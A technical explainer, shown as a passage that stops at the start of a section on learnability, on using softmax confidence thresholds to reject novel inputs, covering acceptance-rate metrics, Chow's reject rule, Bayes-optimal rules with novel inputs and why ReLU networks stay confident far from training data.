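# Softmax confidence thresholds as a filter for novel inputs, and why many novel inputs pass

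## How a softmax threshold accepts or rejects an input

A neural network classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, which its developers choose before training. A classifier trained on photographs of cats, dogs and rabbits will return "cat", "dog" or "rabbit" for a photograph of a car. The predicted class alone doesn't show that the answer is worthless, so engineers often have the system act on a prediction only when the highest class probability reaches a set threshold. They hope that unfamiliar inputs will get low probabilities and be rejected. This filter takes very little compute and does better than chance, but at common settings it accepts many inputs that resemble nothing in the training data.

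### From logits to a confidence

For each input, the network's last hidden layer computes a vector of numbers, the final-layer features. A weighted sum of these features, plus a constant, gives each class a raw score, its logit. Logits can be negative or large and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. With n classes and logits v₁ to vₙ, the probability of class i is

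pᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / (exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + … + exp(vₙ))

Suppose a photograph gets a logit of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for rabbit. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 58.3, gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The prediction is "cat", and its probability, about 0.94, is the input's softmax confidence, which the literature calls the maximum softmax probability or MSP. At a threshold of 0.90 the photograph passes. If the logit for dog had been 3 instead of 1, the confidence would have been 0.72 and the photograph would have failed, even though the prediction would still have been "cat".

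The softmax formula assigns no probability to "none of these", so the probabilities for cat, dog and rabbit add to one even for the photograph of a car. The formula also depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 1, −2 and −3 give the same top probability, 0.94, as logits of 4, 1 and 0. An input with weak scores for every class can therefore get the same probabilities as an input with strong scores.

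Even a modest gap between logits can produce high confidence. With three classes, a lead of 2.9 over both other logits gives a confidence of 0.90. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many overconfident predictions to this fast growth of the exponential, since a small increase in one logit can change the probabilities substantially. Confidence reaches its minimum, one third in this example, only when all the logits are equal, and they remark that softmax outputs are rarely this uniform for inputs from outside the training distribution.

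### The rule and what happens after a rejection

The filter accepts the prediction for an input x if its confidence S(x) is at least the threshold t, and rejects it if S(x) < t. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) gives the rule in this form.

After rejecting an input, the system may abstain or hand the case to a more complex model or a human analyst. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) mentions the last two options for low-confidence decisions. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) describe a use in medical diagnosis, where the classifier would take the easy cases and leave the difficult ones to people. This only works if the difficult cases get low scores.

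The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between filters that inspect the input separately and filters that depend on the classifier's output. A softmax threshold is the second kind, so an engineer can add it to a finished classifier without retraining, but it can only be as good as the confidence score it uses.

The survey also separates two reasons for rejecting an input. The input may be ambiguous because it falls where classes overlap (a blurry animal that could be a cat or a rabbit), or it may be too unlike the training examples. Hendrickx and colleagues are not quite consistent about whether an ordinary neural network can detect the second kind. They group standard networks with models that learn to tell classes apart but not which inputs are common, and they say such models can reject only for ambiguity. Elsewhere they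 write that a relatively low confidence in the top class indicates a novel example. Researchers have since put considerable effort into measuring how reliably it does.

### New classes and damaged images

An input is familiar, or in-distribution, if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and novel, or out-of-distribution (OOD), if it comes from a different one. The classifier could label some novel inputs correctly, but not others.

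The car shown to a pet classifier, an example Xia and Bouganis use, is a new-class input. Its true class is not on the list, so every available answer is wrong. This is usually called semantic shift. A shifted input belongs to a listed class but looks different from the training examples, which the literature calls covariate shift. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) illustrates both with a driving system trained in sunny weather. The system should still recognise a car in snow, which is a shifted input, but it should reject a deer if the list has no class for deer, because the deer is then a new-class input.

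Degraded inputs are shifted inputs damaged by blur, noise, poor light or a worn sensor, such as a photo of a cat taken through a fogged lens. Not every shifted input is degraded. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that separates apes from bears and is then given pictures, which may be perfectly sharp, of kinds of ape that were missing from its training data.

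In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) find no principled way to decide how degraded an image must be to count as novel. They brightened test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and measured a trained network's accuracy at each step. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at a factor of 3 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. They question whether the images at factor 2 should already count as novel, since the network still classifies four in five of them correctly. At the highest brightness, they doubt whether one washed-out picture of a dog should keep the label "dog", so the line between degraded inputs and inputs from a new class can also be unclear.

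### Two tasks for one filter

People use the same threshold for two tasks with different criteria for which inputs should pass. Novelty detection accepts familiar inputs and rejects novel ones, while error detection accepts correct predictions and rejects wrong ones, regardless of where the input came from.

In the brightness experiment, one cat picture brightened by a factor of 4 is far from the training data, but the network still classifies it as a cat. If the filter accepts the picture, that is a false acceptance when the filter's purpose is to detect novel inputs, but a correct one when its purpose is to detect classification errors. The reverse is true when the filter accepts a familiar input that the network misclassifies.

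| Input that passes the threshold | Novelty detection counts | Error detection counts |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, classified correctly | true acceptance | true acceptance |
| Familiar, classified wrongly | true acceptance | false acceptance |
| Degraded, classified correctly | false acceptance | true acceptance |
| Degraded, classified wrongly | false acceptance | false acceptance |
| New-class (always wrong) | false acceptance | false acceptance |

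Guérin and colleagues argue that safety depends on detecting errors and that novelty detection is a poor substitute. To test this, they simulated a perfect novelty detector, using the known origin of each image, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would have caught. When the novel images came from new classes, the median over 18 experiments was below 93%, so in at least half of the experiments the detector missed more than 7% of the errors. All the missed errors were on familiar images. The percentage missed depends on the mix of familiar and novel images in the test, but it cannot reach zero while the classifier still makes errors on familiar images.

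Jaeger and colleagues similarly complain that researchers say they want to catch a classifier's failures, but then test whether a score can pick out images from another dataset. Still, Hendrycks and Gimpel note that recognising out-of-distribution inputs may be useful in practice even when the network handles them fairly well. For example, a maintenance crew would presumably want to know that a lens is fogging before the errors begin.

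Researchers disagree about which inputs the filter should reject. Xia and Bouganis want it to accept familiar inputs that the classifier gets right and to reject both new-class inputs and familiar ones that the classifier gets wrong. They argue that rejecting a familiar input does no harm if the prediction would have been wrong. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) counts shifted inputs of listed classes as familiar, so the filter should reject only new-class inputs, and *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still reports results under that convention. Papers can therefore disagree about whether the filter should accept a fogged picture of a cat.

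### Counting acceptances

The acceptance rate is the share of all inputs that pass the threshold. An operator can measure it on a running system without knowing which inputs should pass. The true acceptance rate (TAR) is the share that pass among inputs that should pass, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share that pass among inputs that should fail. Both TAR and FAR depend on the task, which determines which inputs should pass.

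In a hypothetical test of novelty detection, 950 of 1,000 familiar photographs and 80 of 200 photographs of new classes pass the threshold. The true acceptance rate (TAR) is 95% and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is 40%. The overall acceptance rate is 1,030 out of 1,200, or about 86%, and neither the TAR nor the FAR can be worked out from it alone.

To compare scores or classifiers, researchers usually fix one rate and report the other, most often the FAR at 95% TAR. The tester lowers the threshold until 95% of the inputs that should pass do so, then measures what share of the other inputs also pass. *In or Out?* (2023) defines the metric this way for novelty detection. A lower FAR is better. Because the threshold depends on the data, it may be 0.60 for one classifier and 0.99 for another.

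AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen input that should pass scores higher than a randomly chosen input that should fail, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists, but Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* that it does not guarantee the threshold is easy to find.

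Papers use other names for these rates, which can be confusing. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats familiar inputs as positive, so the FAR becomes the false positive rate, and the FAR at 95% TAR becomes the FPR at 95% TPR, often shortened to FPR95 or FPR@95. Dang and colleagues treat unsafe inputs as positive, so the same quantity becomes their false negative rate at a 95% true negative rate.

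Some papers switch the positive class but keep the name FPR95. The metric then measures the share of familiar inputs that the filter wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the novel ones. Neither version can be calculated from the other. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) points out this usage in a 2019 paper by Hendrycks and others. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists studies that cite one another but switch between the two versions without explanation. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because reversing both the labels and the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

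### Where the filter came from

Pattern recognition researchers have long studied classifiers that can reject an input instead of labeling it. In their survey, Hendrickx and colleagues trace this research to separate 1970 papers by Martin Hellman and by C. K. Chow, whose rule for setting the threshold became the standard reference. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues trace it to a 1957 paper by Chow. The Hendrickx survey also lists work from as early as 1990 that used the softmax outputs of neural networks for rejection.

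In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed softmax confidence as a common baseline for detecting both errors and novel inputs, along with a set of standard tests in vision, language and speech that others could use to measure improvements. The baseline remains in use, and *Know When to Abstain* (2025) defines it the same way, as the largest softmax probability compared with a threshold.

Users of the filter sometimes overlook Hendrycks and Gimpel's warning that "the prediction probability viewed in isolation can be misleading." A classifier of handwritten digits returned an average confidence of 91% when given random noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel argue that the scores are still useful for comparison, because wrong predictions and novel inputs tend to score lower than correct predictions on familiar inputs, even when all of the scores are high.

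AUROC measures how consistently familiar inputs score higher than novel ones, whereas a filter with a threshold fixed in advance at 0.90 depends on the scores themselves. If every familiar input scored 0.99 and every novel one 0.93, the AUROC would be 100%, but the filter would accept every input.

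## The trade-off between true and false acceptances

Raising the threshold makes the filter reject more of the novel inputs, but also more of the familiar ones. For a given classifier and score, the operator can choose only among the pairs of true acceptance rate (TAR) and false acceptance rate (FAR) that the possible thresholds produce. The task considered here is novelty detection, until the discussion of Chow's rule below introduces costs.

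### How the threshold traces the ROC curve

As functions of the threshold t, the two rates are

TAR(t) = probability that S(x) ≥ t when x is familiar

FAR(t) = probability that S(x) ≥ t when x is novel

An input that passes at a threshold of 0.90 also passes at 0.80, so raising the threshold can never increase either rate. A hypothetical filter might behave like this:

| Threshold | TAR | FAR |
|---|---|---|
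| 0.50 | 99% | 85% |
| 0.70 | 95% | 60% |
| 0.90 | 85% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 60% | 10% |

Plotting TAR against FAR for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Joining these four points and the corners of the plot with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 83%. Moving the threshold from 0.70 to 0.99 cuts the FAR from 60% to 10%, but the filter also rejects another 35 of every 100 familiar inputs. No threshold gives both a TAR of 95% and a FAR of 5%, so an operator who wants both would need a different score or classifier.

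How much the operator has to give up depends on how far the scores of familiar and novel inputs overlap, as Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak point out in *ASAT* (2025). For an illustration, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, use scores that follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres four standard deviations apart. A threshold that lets through 5% of the novel inputs then lets through 99% of the familiar ones. If the centres were only two standard deviations apart, a FAR of 5% would mean a TAR of 64%, and a TAR of 95% would mean a FAR of 36%. The AUROC in that second case is 92%, which sounds much better than a filter that accepts over a third of novel inputs. (Softmax confidence cannot follow a bell curve exactly, since it stops at 1, but the ROC curve depends only on how the scores rank the inputs.)

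Filters with equal AUROCs can have very different FARs at the same TAR. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) simulated three detectors, each with an AUROC of 84.7%. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar inputs, one detector accepted about 46% of novel inputs and another about 80%.

### Setting the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass

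To choose t, developers usually take familiar inputs that they kept out of training, compute the softmax confidence of each, and set t so that 95% of them pass. With 1,000 such inputs, sorted from lowest to highest confidence, t is the 51st value. Leaving ties aside, the 50 inputs below it fail and the other 950 pass. The procedure doesn't need class labels, because novelty detection doesn't depend on whether the predictions are right. It doesn't need novel inputs either, which is useful because developers usually have plenty of familiar data but, as Vishwakarma and colleagues note, don't see the different kinds of novel input before deployment.

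The procedure fixes the TAR as long as the familiar inputs encountered in use resemble the validation inputs. With 1,000 validation inputs, the sampling error is about 0.7 percentage points. The FAR remains unknown because it depends on the scores of novel inputs, which the procedure doesn't use. The same threshold might accept 10% of one kind of novel input and 90% of another. On OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, Vishwakarma and colleagues report FARs of 60% to 96% at thresholds chosen this way.

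Measuring the FAR on a few novel inputs collected beforehand gives some idea of the filter's quality, but no guarantee. Vishwakarma and colleagues point out that the FAR can fluctuate strongly after deployment, even if the familiar inputs stay the same, because the novel inputs may change.

Published tests can make choosing a threshold look easier than it is. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that testers often set a separate threshold for each novel dataset, while a deployed system needs a single threshold for all inputs. Their objection applies most directly to the reversed version of FPR95, in which the threshold must reject 95% of the novel inputs. That threshold changes with each novel dataset, and an operator cannot set it without already having the novel inputs. For the FAR at 95% TAR, an operator can set the threshold in advance, although the FAR measured on the test data may not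 hold in deployment.

An operator could also set a limit on the FAR and accept whatever TAR results. Vishwakarma and colleagues look for the lowest threshold that keeps the FAR under a limit such as 5%. This threshold doesn't depend on the familiar inputs or on how common novel inputs are, but someone has to recognise novel inputs while the system is running. In their design, experts examine every rejected input and a random sample of the accepted ones. Without the sample, the FAR estimate would leave out novel inputs that passed the filter.

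### The acceptance rate and the novel share of accepted inputs

Let p be the share of novel inputs among everything the system receives. Out of N inputs, (1 − p)N are familiar and pass at the rate TAR, and pN are novel and pass at the rate FAR. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives the acceptance rate:

A = (1 − p)·TAR + p·FAR

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, call this the total coverage. Dividing the accepted novel inputs by all accepted inputs gives

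novel share of accepted inputs = p·FAR / A

The same researchers use precision, the complement of this share, in an earlier paper, *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023).

Suppose a filter with a TAR of 95% and a FAR of 60% receives 10,000 inputs, first with 2% of them novel and later with 20%.

| | p = 2% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs received | 9,800 | 8,000 |
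| Familiar inputs accepted | 9,310 | 7,600 |
| Novel inputs received | 200 | 2,000 |
| Novel inputs accepted | 120 | 1,200 |
| All inputs accepted | 9,430 | 8,800 |
| Novel share of accepted inputs | 1.3% | 13.6% |

The acceptance rate falls only from 94.3% to 88.0%, while false acceptances rise tenfold. For each percentage point that p rises, the acceptance rate falls by TAR − FAR, here 0.35 of a point. The closer the FAR is to the TAR, the less the acceptance rate moves, so an operator who watches only that rate gets the least warning when the filter is worst at separating novel inputs from familiar ones.

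Even an operator who knows the TAR cannot work backwards from the acceptance rate to the number of false acceptances. Solving the identity for p gives p = (TAR − A) / (TAR − FAR), which requires the unknown FAR. With a TAR of 95%, an acceptance rate of 88% fits all of these cases:

| Share of novel inputs | FAR | Novel inputs accepted, of 10,000 received | Novel share of accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
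| 10% | 25% | 250 | 2.8% |
| 20% | 60% | 1,200 | 13.6% |
| 50% | 81% | 4,050 | 46.0% |

The filter in the first example helps only a little. At p = 20%, it lowers the novel share from 20% of the inputs received to 13.6% of those accepted. Lowering that share to 1% with the same TAR would require an FAR below 4%.

Operators seldom know p. Xia and Bouganis write that practitioners cannot control it and are likely to know very little about it, and Franc and colleagues add that it often changes over time. However, Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024) write in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* that operators in industry may be able to estimate p from logged data.

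The example holds TAR and FAR constant while p grows. In practice, p may well grow because a new kind of novel input has appeared, and then FAR changes too. The calculation also counts novel inputs rather than errors, and the classifier may still label some degraded inputs correctly.

### Chow's rule

The 95% figure is a convention and doesn't reflect how harmful an error or a rejection is. C. K. Chow's rule, which addresses error detection on familiar inputs, derives the threshold from those harms. Chow describes the rule's properties in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

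Let a correct prediction cost nothing, an error cost 1 and a rejection cost c. Let m(x) be the true probability of the most likely class for the input x. Accepting the prediction then has an expected cost of 1 − m(x), the probability that it is wrong, and rejecting it costs c. The filter should accept if

m(x) ≥ 1 − c

Accepting and rejecting a prediction have the same expected cost when its probability of being right equals the threshold, 1 − c, where c is the cost of rejecting divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs €200 and a human check costs €10, then c is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.95. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, keep c below 0.5, so that rejecting is always better when the prediction has less than an even chance of being right. They also observe that the classifier doesn't have to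 estimate the exact probability, only put each input on the correct side of the threshold. At c = 0.2, for example, the threshold is 0.8, so inputs with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 both pass.

Chow's rule assumes that the operator knows the true probabilities, but softmax confidence is only an estimate of m(x). If an overconfident network still ranks inputs in order of m(x), a different threshold will accept exactly the same inputs as Chow's rule. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, describe a case where no single threshold gives the best set of rejections. Where two classes overlap, the classifier overestimates the probability of one and underestimates that of the other, so it needs a higher threshold for the first class and a lower one for the second.

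With true probabilities, an operator could calculate the error rate without labels because, as Chow pointed out, it follows from the rejection rate at each threshold. If the operator raises the threshold from 0.90 to 0.91, each newly rejected prediction has roughly a 9.5% chance of being wrong. If those inputs make up 1% of the total, rejecting them removes errors equal to about 0.095% of all inputs. Adding up such steps from the current threshold to 1 gives the share of all inputs that currently pass with a wrong prediction. If the operator uses softmax confidence instead, any errors in it carry over into the sum.

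Chow's rule also assumes that the distribution does not change. The probability m(x) describes inputs from the training distribution, whose true class is always one of the classifier's classes. A photograph of a car shown to the pet classifier breaks this assumption. Every label is wrong, so accepting one incurs a loss of 1 however high the confidence is. In Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues' terms, Chow's rule handles ambiguity but not novelty.

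### The optimal rule when some inputs are novel

Narasimhan and colleagues derived the Bayes-optimal rule for a mixture of familiar and novel inputs, meaning the rule with the lowest expected loss when all the distributions are known. Franc, Prusa and Paplham derived the same kind of rule at about the same time. Their version, which states the losses separately, is easier to follow.

The loss is still 1 for an error on a familiar input and c for rejecting a familiar input. Let k be the additional loss from accepting a novel input instead of rejecting it. The rule also depends on the probability density of x among familiar inputs, p_in(x), and among novel inputs, p_out(x). The ratio g(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x) is large for inputs that are more typical of the novel distribution.

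Before anyone looks at an input, the odds that it is novel are p / (1 − p). By Bayes' theorem, the odds after seeing x are p / (1 − p) multiplied by g(x). Comparing the expected costs of accepting and rejecting, Franc and colleagues arrive at a rule that amounts to accepting x if

m(x) ≥ 1 − c + k · [p / (1 − p)] · g(x)

The first part of the right-hand side, 1 − c, is Chow's threshold. The rest is the cost k times the odds that this particular input is novel. The confidence needed for acceptance therefore varies from input to input. With c = 0.1 and k = 1, the thresholds are:

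| g(x) | Threshold at p = 2% | Threshold at p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.1 | 0.902 | 0.925 |
| 1 | 0.920 | always reject |
| 4 | 0.982 | always reject |
| 10 | always reject | always reject |

"Always reject" means that the threshold exceeds 1, so no confidence is high enough. At p = 20%, an input equally typical of both distributions has a 20% chance of being novel. Accepting it has an expected loss of at least 0.20, while rejecting it has an expected loss of 0.08 (an 80% chance of turning away a familiar input, at a loss of 0.1). The filter should therefore reject the input even if the classifier is certain that it is a cat, assuming it is a pet at all.

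Narasimhan and colleagues start from a limit on the share of inputs that the system may reject, and write the rule with weights in place of explicit costs. The filter rejects x if

(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − m(x)) + c_out · g(x) > c_in

Here c_in is the weight on rejecting a familiar input and c_out is the weight on accepting a novel one. Both depend partly on p. If c_out is zero, the density ratio drops out and the rule becomes Chow's rule with a fixed threshold. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, misclassified familiar inputs carry no weight, as in pure novelty detection. The confidence then drops out, and the filter should decide by the density ratio alone. Softmax confidence can still detect novelty, but only to the extent that it happens to be low where the density ratio is high.

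In the version with separate costs, the threshold is fixed at 1 − c when there are no novel inputs (p = 0) or when accepting them does no extra harm (k = 0). When there are novel inputs, a higher fixed threshold can also be optimal. If g(x) depends only on the confidence and never rises as the confidence rises, more confident inputs never have higher odds of being novel. Both parts of the rule then favour accepting the more confident input, so a single cut-off on m(x), above 1 − c, accepts the right inputs. Engineers who use a fixed softmax threshold to catch novel inputs are in effect hoping that their data roughly meet this condition.

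An input from a new class can receive higher confidence than a familiar one, even from a perfect classifier. Suppose the pet classifier, trained only on cats, dogs and rabbits, receives a photograph that has an 80% chance of showing a fox, 18% a cat, 1% a dog and 1% a rabbit. A perfect classifier would divide the probability among the three known classes and return 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.90 for cat. Another photograph certainly shows a pet, with probabilities of 80% for cat, 10% for dog and 10% for rabbit, so its confidence is 0.80. A threshold of 0.85 would accept the first photograph, which probably shows a fox, and reject the second. Better calibration on familiar inputs would not help, because the classifier's probabilities for cats, dogs and rabbits are already correct.

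In the first version of their paper, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) give a simpler case where all the known classes are equally likely. With ten known classes, the confidence is then 0.10 whether the chance of an unknown class is 1% or 99%. They prove that for some distributions, no threshold makes the softmax filter's decisions optimal. They also show that in this setting the optimal filter rejects an input when its confidence is above a certain level, the opposite of the usual rule. But that level varies from input to input, so the result doesn't mean that high confidence is generally a sign of novelty.

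To apply the optimal rule, an operator has to estimate g(x), but familiar data contain no direct information about p_out(x). Franc and colleagues proved that no algorithm that learns from familiar data alone is guaranteed to come close to the optimal rule for every combination of familiar and novel distributions, however much data it gets. The only exception is the trivial case where all the filters it can choose from make the same decisions. Even so, a filter may work well on particular kinds of novel input. Both research groups also propose estimating the ratio from unlabelled inputs recorded in deployment, where familiar and novel inputs occur together.

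## What can be proved about confidence on novel inputs

The optimal filter depends on how likely an input is to be novel, which a softmax classifier doesn't estimate. Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. After this kind of training, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) note in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, softmax turns the logits into an estimate of each class's probability given the input. But every training example belongs to a known class, so the estimate takes for granted that the new input does too:

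pᵢ ≈ P(class i | x, known class) = P(class i | x) / P(known class | x)

The photograph that probably showed a fox got its confidence of 0.90 in this way, as 0.18 / 0.20. The confidence would have been the same if both numbers had been ten times smaller, as in 0.018 / 0.020. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a 2025 paper, bases its criticism of classifier-based detectors on this kind of mismatch.

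The training loss has no term for parts of the input space where familiar inputs never occur. The network still computes logits there, using weights fitted to other inputs.

### Adding a constant to every logit

Logits of (4, 1, 0) and (1, −2, −3) give the same confidence because adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), which cancels in the softmax formula.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, write the logarithm of the confidence as a difference:

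log(confidence) = largest logit − log(sum of the exponentials)

For the two sets of logits above, this is 4 − 4.07 and 1 − 1.07, or −0.07 both times. The subtraction removes the overall level of the logits. Liu and colleagues show how this can discard a useful difference between two images, using a network trained on CIFAR-10. One image came from CIFAR-10 and the other was a house number from the SVHN dataset. Their confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, but the logarithms of the summed exponentials were 11.19 and 7.11.

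They argue that training tends to raise this level on familiar inputs, but cross-entropy alone doesn't guarantee it. The loss depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities, so it would stay the same if the network added a constant to all of an input's logits, even a different constant for each input.

### Inputs far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that confidence can approach 1 on inputs arbitrarily far from the training data. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and from common components such as convolutions, residual connections and pooling. If the weights meet a mild condition, then for almost any input x, the network's confidence on αx tends to 1 as the number α grows.

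The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input. While the same units stay on, every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with one such formula per class in each region. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot come back to it. The ray traced by αx must eventually enter a last region and stay there, and from then on the logit of class k is

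f_k(αx) = α · (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k holds the weights for class k in that region and a_k is the constant. The lead of class k over class l is

α · (v_k − v_l) · x + (a_k − a_l)

The first term grows in proportion to α while the second stays fixed, so the logit that rises fastest eventually exceeds all the others by a growing margin, even if the input does not resemble that logit's class. With logits of α(2, 1, 0), the confidence is 0.67 at α = 1, 0.95 at α = 3 and 0.99 at α = 5.

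Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only delays the effect. With a divisor of 10, the confidence in this example reaches 0.99 at α = 50 instead of α = 5.

The condition on the weights is that no two classes have the same v in any region. If the two leading classes had the same v, the gap between their logits would stop growing and the confidence would level off below 1. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine this happening in a normally trained network, except where its output is constant. They also don't know how training could force classes to have the same v.

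In hospital data, a single measurement may drift while the others stay normal. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, studied this case by scaling one feature instead of the whole input. They found that, under somewhat stronger conditions on the weights, the prediction settles at a fixed value as the measurement becomes more extreme, and so does the network's uncertainty. Their result extends to several other uncertainty measures and to ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. An ensemble's confidence also settles, though it can settle below 1 if its members favor different classes.

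### Architectures that escape the theorem

Radial basis function (RBF) networks behave in the opposite way. Their logits are sums of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training examples, so far from all the examples every logit approaches zero and the probabilities become equal. Hein and colleagues also calculated how far is far enough. With K classes, every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

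r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε))

Here γ sets how narrow the bumps are, and A is the largest difference between two classes' bump heights, added up over all the examples. For ten classes with γ = 1 and A = 100, every probability lies between 0.09 and 0.11 beyond a distance of about 2.6 from the data. A softmax classifier can therefore have low confidence far from the data. ReLU networks lack this property because of how they extrapolate.

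The proof also fails for networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer separately for each input. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that this keeps the logits bounded. Transformers, the architecture of most current language models, normally include layer normalisation. Batch normalisation doesn't bound the logits in this way, because it rescales new inputs with constants fixed during training.

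Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a related result for infinitely wide networks that predict a number instead of a class. One layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps its output, averaged over random starting weights, bounded at any distance from the training data. Without one, some training sets make that average grow without bound. The bound depends on how training proceeds, because some layer-normalised networks that fit the training data equally well can have outputs of any size.

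A network with bounded logits can still be highly confident on inputs far from its training data. With ten classes, a logit that exceeds every other by 10 gives a confidence of 0.9996, which passes a threshold of 0.99.

Another possible remedy is to add "none of these" as an extra class. If its logit is an ordinary weighted sum, the theorem still applies to the enlarged network, and the class with the highest logit far from the data may still be "cat". Rashid and colleagues instead compute the extra logit from the squares of the final-layer features, with positive weights. If the logit for "cat" grows as 2α and the extra one as 0.1α², the two are equal at α = 20, and the extra logit is higher by 30 at α = 30. They proved that in a ReLU network, under a similar condition on the weights, the extra class eventually has the highest logit in almost every direction. They have no such proof for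 novel inputs closer to the training data, and for those they train the extra class on a separate collection of novel images.

### What the theorem means for images

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so nobody can scale an image indefinitely. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images. Pearce and colleagues go further and argue that low-dimensional intuitions about softmax confidence are misleading.

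Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then moved every value outside the valid range to the nearest limit, and at least 98.7% of the resulting images still got a confidence above 95%. These images are valid but strange. After scaling by 8.1, about 88% of the values in a uniformly random image are at the maximum, so most of the picture is white.

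Hein and colleagues also tried to lower the confidence through training. Their first method, CEDA, makes half of each training batch noise images, and the loss penalises high confidence on them. The second, ACET, alters each noise image to raise the network's confidence, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then trains on the altered version. For a CIFAR-10 network, the table gives mean confidence, followed by the FAR at 95% TAR for novelty detection. "Altered noise" means noise images changed in the same way at test time.

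| Novel images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.5%; 81.8% | 10.0%; 0.0% | 10.0%; 0.0% |
| Altered noise | 100%; 100% | 98.5%; 98.3% | 11.2%; 0.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0%; 78.3% | 32.7%; 14.6% | 26.3%; 11.8% |
| Other objects and animals (CIFAR-100) | 76.4%; 71.5% | 76.1%; 72.0% | 76.4%; 71.1% |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 73.8%; 66.7% | 73.5%; 68.0% | 74.5%; 67.7% |

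Both methods work almost perfectly on plain noise, bringing confidence close to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes. They also help a great deal with house numbers, without increasing the classifier's test error. But they make almost no difference on photographs of other objects and of classrooms, so low confidence on noise evidently doesn't guarantee low confidence on every image from outside the training classes.

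ACET does not change the architecture, so the theorem still applies. The median scaling factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) reran ACET and CEDA for comparison with their own method in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, and found a much smaller gain on house numbers. In their CIFAR-10 network, ACET lowered the mean confidence on house numbers only from 84.2% to 82.2%, and CEDA lowered it to 71.6%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, ACET's FAR at 95% TAR was 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points worse than with ordinary training on all five novel datasets. The two groups used different training settings, so it is hard to say why their results on house numbers differ so much, but ACET is clearly not a dependable fix.

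### What an algorithm can learn from familiar data alone

Hein and colleagues' theorem covers one kind of network. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any algorithm can learn to reject inputs from new classes when it trains only on familiar ones. They call the task learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best filter available to it as the number of familiar examples grows. The algorithm must do this at a guaranteed rate for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration.

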